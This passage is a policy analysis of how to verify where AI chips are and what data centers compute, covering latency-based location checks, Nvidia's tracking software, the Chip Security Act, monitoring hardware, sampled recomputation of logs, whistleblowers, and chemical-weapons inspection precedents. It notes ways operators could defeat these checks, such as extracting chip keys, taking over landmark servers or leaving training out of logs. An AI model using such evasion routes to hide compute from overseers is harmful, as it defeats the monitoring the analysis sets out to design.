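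Suppose a company has a license to use chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark server is across the strait in Singapore. A chip in Johor can reply within a few milliseconds, while a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, needs at least 38 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shanghai. A reply after 40 milliseconds is inconclusive because it could come from Shanghai or from Johor over a bad connection.

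A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make a chip in Shanghai look closer than it is, because the signal needs a minimum time to cover the distance. Putting a relay computer in Singapore doesn't help, because the relay still has to wait for the chip's signature.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could shorten response times by using private fiber and fast connections. This works against a system that estimates distance from ordinary internet delays, but it does not break the 1,000 km limit, which already assumes a perfectly straight cable. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a radio link could extend the limit for a 10-millisecond response to 1,500 km. Singapore is farther than that from the Chinese mainland, so the test would still work there. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key, or took over a landmark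 server, could defeat the test completely.

Response time alone may not show which side of a border a chip is on. A chip in the Chinese city of Nanning could answer a server in Hanoi, some 300 km away, in about three milliseconds, and so could a chip in much of Vietnam. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining the distances from several servers to narrow down the chip's position, and checking the result against data about the network. This would require many servers near the borders that smugglers use.

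The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have already built a simple version for the H100. The method would also have exposed the alleged Super Micro dummies, because a fake server has no key to answer with.

A chip can respond to a location check only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, and Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. The main sign of smuggling would therefore be a chip that never responds from the data center that bought it. That would give officials a reason to investigate, though by then the chip may be running in China. A rule would need a deadline for each chip's first response and some way to deal with honest owners who keep their machines off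 the internet for security.

For such cases, Avellar and Grunewald propose random recalls. The bureau would pick serial numbers from a list and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. They argue that owners could cope because data centers already replace failed chips. In one set of 1,056 Nvidia chips, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. Embassy staff would have to learn to recognize replicas. Recalls, like inspections, also take far more work per chip than signals do.

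### What a location leaves unknown

A verified location shows that a particular chip was within a certain distance of a server when the chip replied, but not who was using it or what it was computing. Chinese companies can rent chips that stay in Malaysia, which is why the Commerce Department's November rule covers data centers that rent to such companies. Nvidia has also warned foreign cloud companies to limit Chinese clients to 49 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

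This limitation is more serious for an AI moratorium than for an export control. A chip's presence in Shanghai can itself violate an export control, whereas an owner can violate a moratorium with a chip that is still at its registered location. Location verification could supply data for a worldwide chip registry, but an enforcer would still need to check how the chips are used.

Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless see export controls as a trial for future AI treaties. This is plausible technically, since signatures, landmark servers and recalls would work the same way under both. The politics would differ because an export control lets one country monitor chips it has sold to others, whereas countries in a treaty would have to let a rival monitor their own chips, and the rival would need to trust that nobody had tampered with the keys. Chips that China designs and makes itself would not carry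 an American key.

### Nvidia, China and the fear of a remote switch

China objected before the United States had required any tracking. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

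Nvidia denied that its chips had any such functions and said it didn't install secret tracking devices. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let the manufacturer or a government disable a chip remotely.

In December 2025 Nvidia released software that can locate its chips. Customers install it on their own servers, and it sends data on the chips' health, use and location to Nvidia's cloud service, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Anyone can inspect the code, and the program can't disable or control a chip. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

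Nvidia then required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official partners with preferred access to chips, Tom's Hardware reports. On November 30, 2026, it made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the software lets customers prove their chips' location in government audits and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how the audits will verify locations.

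None of this strictly contradicts what Nvidia said in 2025, because the tracking is public and the company says it still has no remote switch. But a Chinese official could fairly say that the suspicion about tracking proved partly right within 18 months. A buyer who accepted Nvidia's assurances in 2025 might now wonder how long the company will go without a remote switch, particularly when the US government can require changes by law.

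The Chip Security Act would not oblige the department to demand a kill switch, but it does not plainly prohibit one. Under the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in June, nothing in the act may "be construed to direct" the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, therefore overstates its protections when it writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. Within two years, the department would also have to study methods of preventing unauthorized use, and it could then require stronger mechanisms.

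Location data can reveal that 10,000 chips have gone to a country that won't return them, but it can't stop the chips from training a model, so someone enforcing a moratorium would have good reason to want a way to turn them off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses chips that determine their own location and restrict their own operation in forbidden areas. Such a chip would enforce the rule without an inspector or a court, but a network fault might cause it to shut down a hospital's computers. If an attacker gained control of the shutdown function, every data center that used the chip would be vulnerable at once. Buyers in other countries would also have to consider that the US government might use the function in an unrelated dispute.

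### Whether tracking makes chips less secure

Critics argue that tracking alone could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares tracking to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting telephone calls while keeping the means to decrypt them. The government said the chip was secure, but in 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

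The comparison with Clipper is a stronger argument against a kill switch than against a location check. Clipper gave the government access to what people said. A chip that signs a message from a landmark server reveals its identity and approximate distance, but not the data it is processing. Still, the check needs new firmware and a network connection, and programmers can make mistakes in both. Spies and saboteurs would also be interested in records of where every large cluster is. The risk that tracking adds therefore depends on how the department designs it. A signed reply reveals much less than Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on how heavily customers use their chips.

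### Buyers who look elsewhere

Customers who dislike tracking may buy from a company that does not impose it. Each such sale would reduce Nvidia's income and put another chip outside the enforcer's records. To address this risk, the June text of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department compare American chips with foreign ones each year. The department could waive the tracking requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and the department's other export powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips.

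Nvidia has little left to lose in China, the most obvious place for buyers to leave. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, Eastland reports, although it sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. Customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore matter more to this argument. They have few alternatives to Nvidia today, so Nvidia can make its software a condition of preferred access. They will depend on Nvidia less if Chinese chips improve. A third bill in the defense package, the Match Act, aims to slow that improvement by pressing allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

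Tracking could also win customers. Under the June text, the department would consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, so a country that now has trouble getting a license might get one by accepting location checks. Some governments already want more oversight. After reporters traced servers in a Shanghai data center to a Malaysian customer, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose who was buying its chips in his country, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

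### Extending tracking to American owners

The technology would work just as well on chips in the United States. They have the same kind of key as exported chips, and once Nvidia has written the firmware and set up the servers, covering American owners would cost little more. The obstacle for now is legal, because the Chip Security Act's requirements apply to chips sent to or within a foreign country. Its powers come from export control law, which does not cover an American company that buys chips from Nvidia and keeps them in the United States. Congress would have to pass another law to require tracking of that company's chips.

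A moratorium would need such a law, since the United States has more AI computing capacity than any other country. Operators of large data centers would lose little privacy, because the sites are already hard to hide. A signal from the chips would mostly confirm location reports like those that Executive Order 14110 required.

The loss of liberty would be greater if a few hundred chips became enough to train a forbidden model, because tracking would then reach small companies, university laboratories and perhaps people with machines at home. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to monitor a radio beeper inside a private house, because the beeper revealed something they could not have observed from outside. A location check on a chip in someone's basement might do the same. The agents in *Karo* were following particular suspects, whereas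 a chip registry would cover every owner, whether or not they were suspected of anything.

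## Checking what a data center computes without reading its data

A chip registry does not show whether an operator is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors could find out by reading everything on the machines, but few operators would let them see model weights, customers' private data or, in some data centers, military secrets. Under a treaty, the inspectors might work for the rival state that would gain most from stealing this information.

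The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. It adds that the same scheme might be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for the Coca-Cola formula.

Arms control negotiators faced a similar conflict in 1963, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Inspections offered reassurance but also gave the other side a chance to spy. The two governments never settled the matter, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

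### Four claims to check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that governments enforce rules on large training runs by checking saved copies of a model's weights. The scheme adapts proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for checking that a model came from a claimed training run. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced those weights, and inspectors could later retrieve the copies and check the proof. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large untracked stock. The scheme excludes consumer devices and is meant to keep developers' models and data confidential.

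*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, divides verification into four claims. After an operator declares its large AI clusters and their uses, inspectors have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that the rules allowed it, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that the operator has no undeclared clusters. The system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator will exploit whichever claim the inspectors check worst.

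The paper describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, three that use equipment and three that rely on people. Each could in principle cover all four claims, but they apply only to work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

A second long study, the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), covers five families of possible agreements. It makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions will be more robust. The two studies favor somewhat different tools. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that the Oxford report includes advance approval of training runs and limits on the speed of connections between chips, while Baker and colleagues include neither. Advance approval restricts liberty more than a check after the fact, because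 it lets the authority prevent work as well as learn about it.

### Records made by the chip

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chip. One of them, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record the code and data the chip works on and sign a certificate stating, for example, that a certain model came from a certain training program. Confidential computing, which cloud companies already offer, could let inspectors test the model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the operator.

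This layer gives a more complete view of what a chip does than any other. But inspectors have to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it, and the chip sits in the operator's building. This layer could also expose the most if its security failed, because it handles the code and data themselves.

Baker and colleagues say such features have a mixed record at best. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so a serious one might force owners to replace their chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

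Parts of the technology already work. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, reports that current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or running the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

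### Monitors outside the chip

The second and third layers use separate devices, so inspectors do not have to trust the AI chips. Network taps, the second layer, copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. Software compares the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Analog sensors, the third layer, measure quantities such as power use and temperature, which inspectors can use to estimate how much work the chips are doing.

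Both the operator and the inspector would need to trust these devices. The operator might suspect a tap of spying, and the inspector might suspect the operator of tampering with it. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices with simple, open designs, which both sides would examine before use and take apart at random afterward. The operator could keep the devices off the internet and limit what they send out. Tamper-resistant enclosures would protect the devices and the servers, and inspectors would check a random sample for signs of interference. Engineers still have to design suitable enclosures. Security cameras could also help, as they do in the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections of nuclear facilities.

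A tap captures actual data, so it can expose much more than a sensor. The most thorough taps would connect to individual chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign the surrounding hardware to fit them. Sensors are easier to add, but precise measurements might require one per chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less exact.

A power reading doesn't contain customers' questions or model weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this lack of detail as a possible advantage between countries that fear leaks. The advantage may shrink, though. War on the Rocks predicts that better AI analysis will improve detection but also reveal more than the parties meant to share.

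For checks that need the weights or data, Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and run its computers, while the data center's operator would guard the room and control everything that left it. Ideally, the cluster would take in a large amount of secret material and output only a yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't help much when a result is ambiguous. Human auditors could design further tests, but they would have to see some intermediate results, and they would learn something about the model from each one. Baker and colleagues mention the Oxford report's idea of physically isolating volunteer auditors. AI auditors could also do this work and have their memory wiped afterward, if they become reliable enough.

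### Recomputing a sample of logged work

Suppose a company declares that it uses 20,000 H100s only for inference. It logs every request with the model, the settings and the answer. A device on the data center's outside connection turns each record into a hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and sends only the hash to the inspectors. They cannot work out the record from its hash, but if the company later changes a single word of the record, the hash no longer matches. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed such a device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). It splits the light signal in the cable so that the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive.

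At the end of the month, the inspectors choose 300 hashes at random. The company delivers the records for those hashes to a trusted cluster, which runs the declared model on the same requests and compares its answers with the recorded ones. The inspectors learn only whether the answers match.

Let *f* be the fraction of the log that is false, perhaps because some chips were training a model when they were supposedly answering requests. A randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* records in a sample are genuine with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

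1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the log is false and the inspectors check 300 records, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99^300). Those 300 checks work about as well for a log of a billion records as for one of a million. If only 0.1 percent of the log is false, 300 checks have about a 26 percent chance of finding a false record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise that chance to 96 percent.

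For a high compute threshold, this is more than sensitive enough. If each record represents the same amount of computing, 1 percent of the log covers the work of 200 chips, which would need more than 40 years to perform 10^26 operations. A company that trained a model on a quarter of its chips would have to falsify about a quarter of its log, and ten checks would have a 94 percent chance of exposing it. But if a dangerous model needed only 10^24 operations, 200 chips could train it in five months, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller discrepancies.

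Recomputation also works only if an honest company's answers come out the same the second time. AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally the answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates exact reproduction on several generations of Nvidia chips. To reproduce an answer this way, the checker must know the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together, so the company would have to log all of this.

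A checker can verify training in a similar way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides a training run into blocks and records the model's state at the start and end of each. The checker can then rerun one block, instead of the whole run, in a protected area of a processor and compare the result with the recorded state, allowing for small rounding differences.

The inspectors never read customers' requests, but the scheme achieves this partly by giving customers less privacy from the company, which has to keep every request in case the inspectors choose it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the company stores the records for as long as the agreement requires. Customers might be unable to have their conversations deleted, and the archive would attract thieves and perhaps prosecutors.

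### Work that was never logged

Inspectors can sample only what is in the log. If the company trained a model and left that work out of the log, *f* could be zero, and inspectors would find no violation even if they checked every record. Recomputation proves that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else.

The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed narrows this gap by hashing all the data that enters or leaves the data center. Someone who trained a hidden model there would then have trouble getting it out without leaving a record. The device does not stop the hidden training itself, and it works only if the data center has no other outside connection.

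Sensors could help account for the rest. If the log covers a month's work for 15,000 chips but the power readings indicate that about 20,000 were busy, inspectors can ask what the other 5,000 were doing. The comparison is inexact because different jobs use different amounts of power for the same number of operations, so it works best when a violation takes up a large share of the cluster.

Neither method helps with a data center that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that checks inside monitored sites would still work if dangerous models needed less compute, because inspectors would monitor each chip. The search for hidden sites would fail first, since a small data center looks much like any other building. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities housing 15 percent of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for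 large facilities and could trace 15.7 million of the chips to a company, so a government with access to private records could find many more. But at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have begun to test several of these ideas. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or running inference, then built a detector that raised an alarm when the current looked different, without needing examples of forbidden work. The detector found all 188 training episodes he had hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

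This is a strong result for a device that reads no data, though the chip ran only a small model. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if false alarms were about as frequent on each of 20,000 chips, there would be more than 2,000 an hour. Inspectors would need to combine the signals or set a stricter standard for an alarm. The method also depends on the permitted work being recorded honestly at the start. If that recording is wrong, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

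Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that these systems might check, including that a cluster does only inference or that it runs a particular model that has passed certain tests. Inspectors would not receive the weights, the training data or the customers' data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a design from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, uses the same two methods and aims for equipment that operators could quickly add to existing data centers.

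The most realistic trial is in Europe, where the startup Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute will plan its own attacks on the system without showing them to Lucid in advance, and the results will become public even if the system fails. The 18-month project aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a consistent error of that size would equal the work of 10,000 chips, enough for 10^26 operations in ten months.

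Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty and can't cover undeclared chips. It cites Amodo's review of the field, which lists physical audits, the security of recomputation servers and the correct installation of taps as "not on track". Testers had not yet begun to attack recomputation systems.

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle to a demonstration. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that their device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller amount for parts. Nobody had built or tested it when they wrote, and equipping a working data center would cost more. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring hardware, and a funder had announced another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. These are small sums in an industry that spends billions of dollars on a single cluster.

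In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies said in a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI deliberately (quoted in Fortune 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

A moratorium could begin without better verification tools if governments were willing to switch data centers off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, infers that a treaty signed today would probably mean switching data centers off, with inspectors and satellites checking compliance (*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, blog post, December 1, 2026). Better tools would let operators turn them back on. This seems a fair reading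 of the prototypes. Physical inspection is already in use, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, but it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously.

The confidential methods therefore matter most to people who want AI services to continue during a moratorium. They could spare customers and developers a great deal of intrusion if the rule is simple. For example, sensors might be enough to check that a cluster does no training. But checking that a permitted model has no dangerous abilities requires someone to test it, and the developer has to trust the place where the testing happens.

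### Relying on staff

The three layers that rely on people are available sooner. Whistleblower programs, the fourth layer, draw on what employees know about their employer's work. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of the company's declarations in confidence, so they could recognize false ones. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person, making it harder for a company or a state to silence them. A program could also offer anonymity and financial rewards.

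A whistleblower program needs no new technology, and it can limit reports to violations of the agreement. Inspectors have to trust that someone who knows about a violation will report it, and the employer has to trust employees not to reveal unrelated secrets. Silence is less likely when many people are involved, though a small and loyal group could still keep a secret. The papers that introduced GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini listed 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and these lists probably leave out many people who build or maintain data centers.

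Automation weakens this layer because fewer people need to know about a project. Baker and colleagues expected some human managers and maintenance workers to remain, and suggested that developers might have to train AI engineers to report violations. The company staff who signed the July 2026 statement were worried about this automation, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing their successors.

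Interviews with staff, the fifth layer, are equally ready for use. They depend on inspectors noticing lies, and they can expose trade secrets unless both sides agree on the questions beforehand. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence is the sixth layer. Agencies would recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers to find evidence of violations. They already do this work and don't need the other side's cooperation. Other countries would have to trust an agency's account, since it can rarely reveal how it learned something. Baker and colleagues prefer national agencies to an international spy service, which would expose states to new risks. They note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

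This layer can intrude far more than the others. A trusted cluster can limit inspectors to one answer about one model, but an agency that reads a researcher's email will learn about the researcher's family, friends and political opinions. The researcher may have done nothing wrong and may never find out about the surveillance. Whistleblower programs intrude much less because employees choose what to report, though an employer that fears leaks has a reason to watch its staff more closely.

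Better equipment would reduce the need for spying on people, but probably not end it. Baker and colleagues want to keep the layers of verification that rely on people even when the technical ones work, because people may notice attempts to tamper with chips or monitors. Sensors and taps also provide little information about an undeclared data center, and finding one may depend on someone who helped build it.

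## Chemical weapons inspectors in private factories

Foreign inspectors have visited private chemical plants since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty bans chemical weapons but can't ban all the chemicals that go into them, because factories also use many of those to make plastics, inks and medicines. Its 193 member states therefore let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check what their chemical companies are doing. Supporters of an AI treaty often cite this arrangement, since AI chips also have mostly harmless uses and mostly belong to private companies.

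### Declarations and routine inspections

The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with few uses except as weapons, such as the nerve agent VX. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. For example, thiodiglycol is used to make both mustard gas and certain inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War and is now used in huge quantities to make plastics. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their owners might be able to convert the plants to weapons production.

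Companies tell their governments each year which chemicals they make above certain quantities, and the governments pass this on to the OPCW. The threshold for a Schedule 3 chemical is 30 metric tons a year. Like a compute threshold, it exempts small users. The OPCW (2025) recorded that 88 states declared relevant facilities or activities for 2023, 68 of them on time.

Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites. They carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, including 130 at plants in the fourth category and 49 at Schedule 2 plants, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The American Chemical Society put the number of declared industrial sites at more than 5,000 in 2014. At the 2025 rate, inspectors would need about 25 years to visit each one once, although they return to the riskier plants more often.

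The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its director-general warned in March 2026 that worsening security, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing that year's plan. The OPCW (2025) budgeted €33 million for verification in 2026, about the price of 1,300 H100 chips. Thirty-two member states were behind on their contributions.

The government gets at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a Schedule 2 plant, and at least 120 hours' notice for a Schedule 3 plant or one in the fourth category. In India, officials from the national authority, NACWC, arrive first to help the company prepare, and the company then briefs the inspectors on its work. The inspectors tour the plant with escorts and compare its equipment and records with the declaration.

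These inspections depend on national law, since a treaty does not by itself oblige a company to let inspectors in. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain chemicals to supply information and admit inspectors, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Many countries have done less, and only 131 member states report having all the basic laws, such as a criminal ban on making chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026).

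### Managed access

Chemical companies have secrets too, including recipes, production methods and the names of their customers. The treaty protects these through managed access, in which the inspected side and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. Under the treaty's verification annex, staff may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If the inspected state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

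The inspected side can also require that samples be tested only for listed chemicals. Inspectors already use instruments that can be set to recognize only those chemicals, so the result does not reveal what else is in the mixture. The trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for AI would give similarly narrow answers.

### The inspection that no state has requested

Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. But under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

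The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, while they watch the exits for vehicles carrying evidence away. Managed access applies throughout, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes short-notice visits to data centers "similar to those conducted by" the OPCW, but the OPCW has never conducted such a visit, which its treaty calls a challenge inspection. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, and none appears to have done so since. The OPCW (2019) recorded no requests even in 2018, when Russian agents used a nerve agent in England and chemical attacks continued in Syria. The OPCW still trains its staff for challenge inspections as a contingency, according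 to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026).

Governments have passed up chances to request challenge inspections. The United States accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention but never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. Governments probably hold back for political reasons. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and helps the accused, a convincing request may reveal an intelligence source, and the accused government can retaliate with a request of its own.

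States have preferred milder methods. Ukraine invited OPCW experts to identify chemicals from the battlefield, and in November 2026 the British government asked for an independent OPCW investigation to establish who was responsible for using them (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). When reports of chemical weapons came from Sudan, the OPCW's director-general told member states that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

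Syria shows how much a government can hide from a system based on declarations. It joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of the weapons it declared. But they reported for years that the declaration was incomplete. After the Assad regime fell in December 2024, documents and site visits confirmed that it had deliberately left out important parts of its program, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). The program may have involved more than 100 locations.

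Inspectors can lose evidence through delay even when a government cooperates. In August 2025 Syrian experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new authorities to keep them in place and waited until it could visit safely. When its team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them on December 24 and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

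### Consent, warrants and the president's refusal

The United States had to reconcile these inspections with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes. Congress did so in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (U.S. Code, *Title 22*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, cites the act as a precedent for restricting private companies to meet treaty commitments.

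Under the act, the government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which is a court's permission for a regulatory inspection. The judge must promptly issue the warrant if the government shows that the plant is subject to reporting and routine inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, and that the visit stays within limits on its purpose, length and frequency. The government does not have to suspect the company of anything. Inspectors may make at most 20 routine visits a year to American Schedule 3 and fourth-category plants combined.

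A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and describe the place and the things to be searched. The stricter standard makes sense because inspectors would be singling out one site on suspicion of a crime. But a foreign government might have good reason to suspect a site and still have no evidence it is willing to show an American judge. The treaty allows for this problem by requiring a state to grant as much access as its constitution permits.

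Once a judge has issued a warrant, anyone who willfully blocks the inspection breaks the law. To protect companies' information, the act bars inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the treaty requires it. The act also bars samples from leaving the country for analysis, although the treaty provides for testing at approved laboratories abroad.

The president can also deny any inspection he determines may threaten national security. That power is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which gives an accused state no right to refuse a challenge inspection. No president has had to use it to refuse one. In an AI treaty, the same exception would probably cover the data centers a rival most wanted to inspect, because both governments regard their leading AI companies as important to national security.

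### When inspectors can enter without a warrant

The act's warrant for routine inspections follows *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In that case, a federal safety inspector asked to inspect the working areas of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused, and the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant. But the Court made the warrant easy to get, since the agency only had to show that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

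The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the rules must limit inspectors enough to take the place of a warrant.

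The U.S. Supreme Court kept this exception narrow in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a manager who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The majority said the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It did not add hotels because running one was not "intrinsically dangerous". Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that a quick look at a guest register was plainly reasonable because criminals often use motels. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little reads the decision as restricting the exception.

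Data centers as a class look more like hotels than mines. Most of their work is harmless, and the Court observed in *Patel* that criminals can misuse almost any business premises. A government would have a better case if it defined the industry narrowly, as the operation of AI clusters above a certain size. The comparison with mining would be more plausible if Congress had found that training on such clusters could kill large numbers of people.

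A moratorium's defenders would still have little history of regulation to rely on. State laws on frontier AI are new and mostly require reports. The majority in *Patel* also said Los Angeles was wise not to argue that its inspection rule itself made hotels closely regulated, so Congress could not count on creating the exception just by ordering inspections. *Burger* helps the defenders somewhat, because New York's junkyard law was fairly recent and the Court relied partly on older rules for similar trades. A court today would probably not treat large clusters as closely regulated, though a few years of federal licensing might change that.

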